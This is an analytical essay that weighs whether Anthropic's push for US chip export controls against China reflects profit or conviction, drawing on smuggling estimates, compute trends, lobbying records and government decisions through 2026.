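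Chip controls help OpenAI and Google about as much as Anthropic, so a company that wanted only the profit could leave the lobbying, and the quarrels it brings, to the other two. Both have been less enthusiastic about the controls than Anthropic. In their March 2025 advice to the White House on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule's three tiers, with China still shut out, but move more countries into the top one, and Google complained that the rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies. That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his instinct was that limiting China's supply of chips doesn't work.

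This difference is partly commercial. Google sells cloud computing around the world, and OpenAI was planning a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates, so a limit on foreign data centres hurt their business more than Anthropic's. But these interests explain the two companies' coolness towards the Diffusion Rule better than they explain Altman's doubts about China.

A critic can answer that Anthropic has more to lose from cheap models. Google also has its search and advertising business, while Anthropic sells little besides Claude, at some of the highest prices in the industry. Futurum Group estimates that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which can compare prices and switch. This is a good explanation of why Anthropic might care more about chip controls than Google does, but a weaker one for OpenAI, which also depends on selling access to its models and clearly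 faces the same pressure. Dean Ball, a policy leader at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that he expected the government to impose "large amounts of regulatory risk" on anyone using Chinese models. Yet OpenAI has not made chip controls its cause in the way Anthropic has. Profit may be part of Anthropic's reason, but something else must account for this difference, and the most obvious explanation is the beliefs of its leaders.

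### What has Anthropic given up?

Anthropic's defenders cite its losses as evidence of sincerity. The clearest loss comes from a September 2025 rule. Anthropic already barred customers in China, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned by firms based there, wherever the company operates. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

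Anthropic's revenue was then running at just over $5 billion a year, according to a company figure cited in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the executive meant $100 million to $300 million, the ban cost Anthropic 2% to 6% of its revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning that much in less than three days, although the lost Chinese business would presumably have grown too. Hughes (2025) reported in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* that the company expected some of these customers to go to its rivals.

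Anthropic gave up significant revenue by banning Chinese-owned customers, which no law required it to do. But its announcement also gave a commercial reason, that these customers could use Claude to improve their own AI through distillation and compete with American technology companies. In July 2026, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reported that Chinese firms were still getting round the ban. The ban is therefore moderate evidence of sincerity. It shows that Anthropic will give up some sales now, though perhaps partly to protect later ones.

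Anthropic's quarrel with Nvidia looked expensive, but Nvidia invested anyway. In November 2025, six months after accusing Anthropic of telling "tall tales", Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Amodei's decision to attack the chip sales after that is more telling, because he had something to lose. He made his North Korea comparison at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, when Nvidia had not yet paid all the money it had promised. AllMind dates the funding round that included part of Nvidia's investment to February.

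Anthropic's worst losses came from its disputes with the government. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 and by June said that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, as Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* traces the break to a fight over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute shows that Anthropic will lose business over a principle, but not that chip controls are one of those principles.

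### The stakes of the critics

Nvidia has far more money directly at stake than Anthropic. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments and told investors to expect about $8 billion in lost sales the following quarter. Those expected lost sales were larger than Anthropic's annual revenue at the time. When Trump approved H200 sales to China, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) estimated that Nvidia could regain "billions of dollars in lost business".

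Nvidia also profits from open-weight models, which Huang defends. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) pointed out that running the best version of K3 takes several million dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. On both chip exports and open models, Nvidia argues for the policy that earns it the most. Anthropic at least opposes one measure that would help it sell Claude, a ban on open models.

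David Sacks's interests are harder to trace. A New York Times investigation in November 2025 found that he still held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Startups that build on cheap models gain when those models stay legal, so some of his holdings probably benefit from the policies he defends. The White House had granted him ethics waivers, and his spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. The count doesn't show the value of each stake or how chip exports would affect it. His holdings justify roughly as much suspicion as Anthropic's business does, and they are no stronger as proof of motive.

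### Has Washington done what Anthropic asked?

If Anthropic had captured the regulator in the strict sense, officials would tend to give it what it wants. On chips they mostly haven't.

Amodei asked for a ban on the H20 in January 2025, and the Trump administration imposed one in April but reversed it in July. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to the Associated Press' *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026).

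In May 2025, within weeks of Anthropic's request to keep the Diffusion Rule, the administration announced that it would not enforce it. Quartz (2026) reported that this opened a gap. For about a year, Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A source in the supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips were sold this way. Amodei and Pottinger had warned about overseas data centres of this kind in January 2025. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance against the practice and presented the guidance as a clarification of rules in force since 2023.

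On 2 December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security and a former technology official in the Biden White House, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he praised the administration for refusing to sell Blackwell chips to China and asked it to refuse "H200-class chips" too. Six days later Trump approved H200 sales to China, though the chip is about six times as powerful as the H20. His administration put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would review applications case by case. The government also collects a 25% tariff on advanced chips that companies import for customers abroad, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced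 AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Amodei's protest at Davos, a week after the rule, did not change it.

For months the approval had little effect. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that a Commerce official told Congress this in late February. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, testified to "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also controlled imports through its own licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

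By November, Commerce Department staff were under pressure to approve more chip exports to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pushed staff to speed up approvals. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a New York Times investigation found that the department had cleared a Beijing firm to assemble H200 servers, though the firm had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company.

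Nvidia has fared better than Anthropic in these decisions. It got the H20 decision reversed, the Diffusion Rule dropped and the H200 approved, although it must give up part of the revenue and the approval did not extend to Blackwell. This doesn't prove that Nvidia captured the regulator either, since the administration had its own reasons, including the revenue and its relations with Beijing. But the case for capture is stronger against Nvidia than against Anthropic.

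Anthropic has come closer to getting what it wants on distillation. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions after the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of copying Fable. Washington has also moved towards testing models before release, as Anthropic wanted, though Anthropic was the first company hurt by the change.

Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that used export controls to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Chris McGuire, who had worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, explained in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, probably including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both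 models from everyone for nearly three weeks. Officials were worried that users could get past the models' safeguards. They had apparently heard this from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and its main supplier of compute. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was.

In April 2025 Anthropic asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights", so it had accepted that such controls could apply to AI models. This order went much further, because it blocked people from using a model whose weights never left Anthropic's control. McGuire complained that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let the chips that make them go to China. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran the government's export controls, warned that overly strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives and encourage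 other countries to develop them. Anthropic's critics make the same argument about chips. The government lifted the order at the end of June, but in October Anthropic warned investors that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more of its models.

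## Does the security case hold, whoever makes it?

If chip controls keep powerful AI away from China's army, they do so whether or not Anthropic profits. Amodei's interest therefore can't make his argument false, and it matters only for the claims that listeners have to take on trust. The fact that he makes such a claim is evidence for it only if he would be less likely to make it if it were false. If he would have made it either way, the fact that he did is not evidence for or against it, and listeners need other evidence.

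Outsiders can check much of the essay. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and compare them with Claude, analysts can estimate how many chips each country has, and smuggling prosecutions leave court records. Other parts depend on Amodei's word or judgement. Only Anthropic knows what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train, and a low figure suited the company because it made DeepSeek's savings look smaller. Amodei also forecasts that AI smarter than almost all humans will arrive in 2026 or 2027.

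The cost of Sonnet affects how impressive DeepSeek's V3 was, but the case for controls hardly depends on it. It rests on four other claims: the strongest AI takes millions of chips, a shortage of chips holds China back, smugglers can't make up the shortage, and the controls hurt China more than they help it.

### Does the strongest AI need millions of chips?

When the essay came out, Marcus doubted Amodei's claim about how many chips would be needed. He pointed out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, and guessed that with the right software a few hundred chips, or even dozens, might be enough. The brain proves that an efficient method exists, but not that anyone will find it soon. Marcus also called 2026-2027 "made up dates". He offered a $100,000 bet, on criteria he had earlier laid out with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, but it concerns only the date, so Amodei could lose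 it and still be right about how many chips are needed.

Expectations for AI varied widely in 2026. In February, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued that the path to superintelligence had become much less clear. By November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was proposing limits that labs would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

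Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, complicated Amodei's premise in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his 4 December reply to Pachocki. He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in ability.

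An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and labs might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 29,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the press reports that Amodei cited were right, DeepSeek already had more chips than that in January 2025, though some were weaker types. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. He guessed that Anthropic's next big model would take 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would require about 435,000 H100s for 100 days at the same rate.

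Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. That claim suits Anthropic's case for controls, so it needs support from elsewhere. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, Josh You put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic paid the equivalent of $2 to $4 an hour for each H100, that would rent 1.1 million to 2.3 million of them for the quarter. Some of those chips serve customers, but the total is in the range Amodei predicted.

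Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. By that formula, a lab with equally good researchers and a tenth of the compute would improve its software about 35% as fast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also tie progress to compute, because both have grown at steady rates since 2019. However, their model assumes that AI can't set off runaway progress through software alone, which is close to the possibility that worries Amodei most.

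The premise therefore holds better for the leading lab than for those behind it. Finding the methods for the world's best model seems to take a vast number of chips, but once those methods are known, training a model of the same quality takes far fewer.

### Does a shortage of chips hold China back?

Chinese developers' own statements support the security case. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named "the embargo on high-end chips" as his main constraint, according to RAND. The shortage looks real, since Chinese buyers also smuggle chips and Moonshot turned away new customers after it released Kimi K3. Executives' statements alone would be weaker evidence, because executives might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak product.

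David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and might be 17 times as powerful by 2027 (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026). Huawei's newest chip still lagged behind Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Feith also cited an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States would produce computing capacity equal to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% as much.

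China trails America by much less in models than in chips. In the essay, Amodei wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models only "temporarily", and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more. That prediction has so far failed for released models. Eighteen months after the essay, K3 came close to Claude Fable 5, which had gone on sale five weeks before it. Brookings also described GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as similar to American models at coding and built entirely on Chinese chips.

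Part of the American lead may be in unreleased models. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported the scores Kaplan published on Anthropic's internal ability index. Fable 5 scored 169.9, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, and an unreleased model from November scored 186.3. For scale, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3, released within a few months of each other in 2025, were 12 points apart. Comparing K3 with products on sale therefore understates how far ahead Anthropic was, unless Moonshot also has a much stronger unreleased model.

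Amodei attributes the narrow gap to distillation. Anthropic had made the same argument in December 2025, when Chhabra told senators that Chinese labs used it to "compensate for their deficit in compute". Moonshot denies having distilled Fable, and the companies that signed the open-weights letter regard distillation as a normal technique. If copying outputs can make up for missing chips, then chip controls alone can't preserve the lead, and they are less decisive than Amodei claimed in January 2025. The explanation also makes his premise hard to refute, since he can attribute a wide gap to the controls and a narrow one to copying. A better test would be to look at abilities that American labs have not yet released, because nobody outside those labs can copy them.

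Even if a follower copies nothing, a shortage of chips delays it more than it stops it. A lab with a tenth of the leader's chips can match today's best model once better methods have cut the compute required to a tenth. How long that takes depends on how fast methods improve. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute required falls about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute and found that the compute required fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

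| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Delay for a lab with a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | Amodei | 20 months |
| 6x | Epoch AI | 15 months |
| 16x | MIRI, low | 10 months |
| 60x | MIRI, high | 7 months |

Amodei told ChinaTalk that he hoped for a lead of up to two years. Even at his own rate of fourfold a year, a tenfold advantage in chips gives a lead of slightly less than two years, and at MIRI's rate it gives less than one year. His figures for DeepSeek are consistent with his rate, however. He guessed that DeepSeek had between a third and a half as many chips as the major American labs, which implies a delay of six to nine and a half months, and he put V3 seven to ten months behind. K3 was closer to the frontier than V3 had been, even though Amodei had expected the gap in chips to grow. This suggests either that the faster rates are more accurate or that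 copying helped K3.

### How much can smugglers hide?

Amodei claimed in the essay that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but $10 billion is hard to hide. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with smuggling AI servers into China. The company makes servers and is one of Nvidia's largest customers. Feith told the committee that the alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion of servers sent through Malaysia and would be the largest export-control case in American history.

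Beyond that one case, Feith cited an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000. At the $20,000 a chip implied by the essay, the median is worth about $13 billion and the range is about $6 billion to $32 billion. The smuggling was spread over several years, and it wasn't entirely secret, since Epoch was able to estimate it. But the chips still arrived, so Amodei seems to have underestimated what smugglers could do.

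By the same estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute, so China had roughly two million H100-equivalents in all. If Amodei's phrase is taken literally, China already has the "millions of chips" he wanted to deny it. But those chips are spread across many companies, and the American output forecast for 2026 alone was several times larger.

Anthropic and Nvidia now agree that chips are being smuggled. In 2025, while Nvidia was seeking licences to sell to China, Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", adding that nobody could put a two-ton system in a backpack. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks had asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether such remarks misled officials. On 3 December 2026, Huang told the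 Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that, by Huang's account, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025 because Nvidia's inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". This admission is better evidence on smuggling than anything Anthropic has said, because Nvidia had dismissed Anthropic's smuggling stories as "tall tales" and Huang had a commercial reason to keep doing so. Huang still maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules, and said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

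Chinese companies can also use chips without smuggling them, by renting them in foreign data centres, including some in Virginia. Feith complained that the US government had known about this for years and done nothing lasting to stop it. On the day Amodei published his essay, Brookings named both the black market and remote access as weaknesses of the controls.

Export controls can still matter even when some chips are smuggled past them. When Chinese companies expected to be able to buy H200s legally, they ordered about three times as many chips for 2026 alone as Epoch's median estimate of the total smuggled up to 2025. The evidence supports Amodei's call for better enforcement but weakens his assurance that the existing controls were "actually working".

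### Do the controls help China?

Brookings argued in January 2025 that "scarcity fosters innovation". American engineers with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineers had to learn how because of the shortage. Once China makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods.

RAND gave three replies a week later. First, it said that labs everywhere look for ways to use less compute. Over the previous 12 years, better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, and for most of that time there were no controls. Second, it said that a shortage of compute also prevents experiments. If having less compute led to better ideas, poor startups would be leading AI instead of the companies that had spent over $500 million on chips. Third, it said that the controls had not had time to work,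 because DeepSeek bought 10,000 A100 chips before the controls began and trained V3 on H800s that were legal when it got them.

The second reply is the strongest, but it shows only that scarcity is a handicap overall. Scarcity could still make engineers more careful. The third reply, that the controls need more time, is much less convincing now, because K3 came out nearly three years after the ban on H800s. Anyone who still believes it has to explain K3 by smuggling, rented chips or distillation. American officials say all three happened to some degree, but if they did, the controls have been failing in practice.

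On Chinese chipmaking, Feith answered that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to spur it on. This shows that China doesn't need controls as a motive, but not that they have no effect on its motivation. Beijing's behaviour is stronger evidence. When Washington approved H200 sales to China, Beijing used import licences to hold back deliveries, and Feith suggested that some officials wanted to force Chinese labs to rely on Huawei. If so, selling more Nvidia chips would do little to weaken China's drive for self-reliance.

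Brookings returned to the subject in February 2026, arguing for looser controls. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman had written that policy should depend on whether AI was accelerating towards superintelligence or levelling off. Brookings applied their test and thought AI was levelling off. It argued that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", that models had become commodities, and that the United States was giving up the world's largest chip market for little in return.

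That premise is now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI ability had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On Anthropic's index, the best Claude score rose 16 points between June and November, counting an unreleased model, while the 10-point gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet took eight months. By the test Brookings adopted, this faster progress is now a reason to tighten the controls. Its complaint that the controls don't work very well still stands, because it never depended on a plateau.

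### Who agrees without selling models or chips?

Some supporters of the controls have nothing to sell. Feith held posts in the State Department and the National Security Council, and Sullivan oversaw the controls at the White House. Their reputations are tied to the policy, which could bias them, but not towards Anthropic's revenue. Two researchers who study compute policy wrote RAND's commentary, which doesn't say who funded their work. These supporters also don't provide fully independent evidence. Feith took his main numbers from Epoch AI, the Institute for Progress and the Council on Foreign Relations, so if those estimates are wrong, much of his testimony is wrong too.

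Among the critics, Brookings discloses funding from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and says donors don't influence its findings. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud computing abroad and might gain from looser rules, but Amazon also has a stake in Anthropic, so it isn't obvious which way the donations would bias Brookings. Marcus had founded two AI startups and was considering a third when he wrote about the essay. He wanted more room for innovative startups, but looser chip exports to China wouldn't obviously have provided it.

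Support in Congress crosses party lines. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that the "door must be slammed shut" on advanced chips going to China. Warren, the leading Democrat, agreed. Amodei had lobbied her in February, but she is an unlikely ally for a company seeking to profit from AI, since in the same statement she called for Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence".
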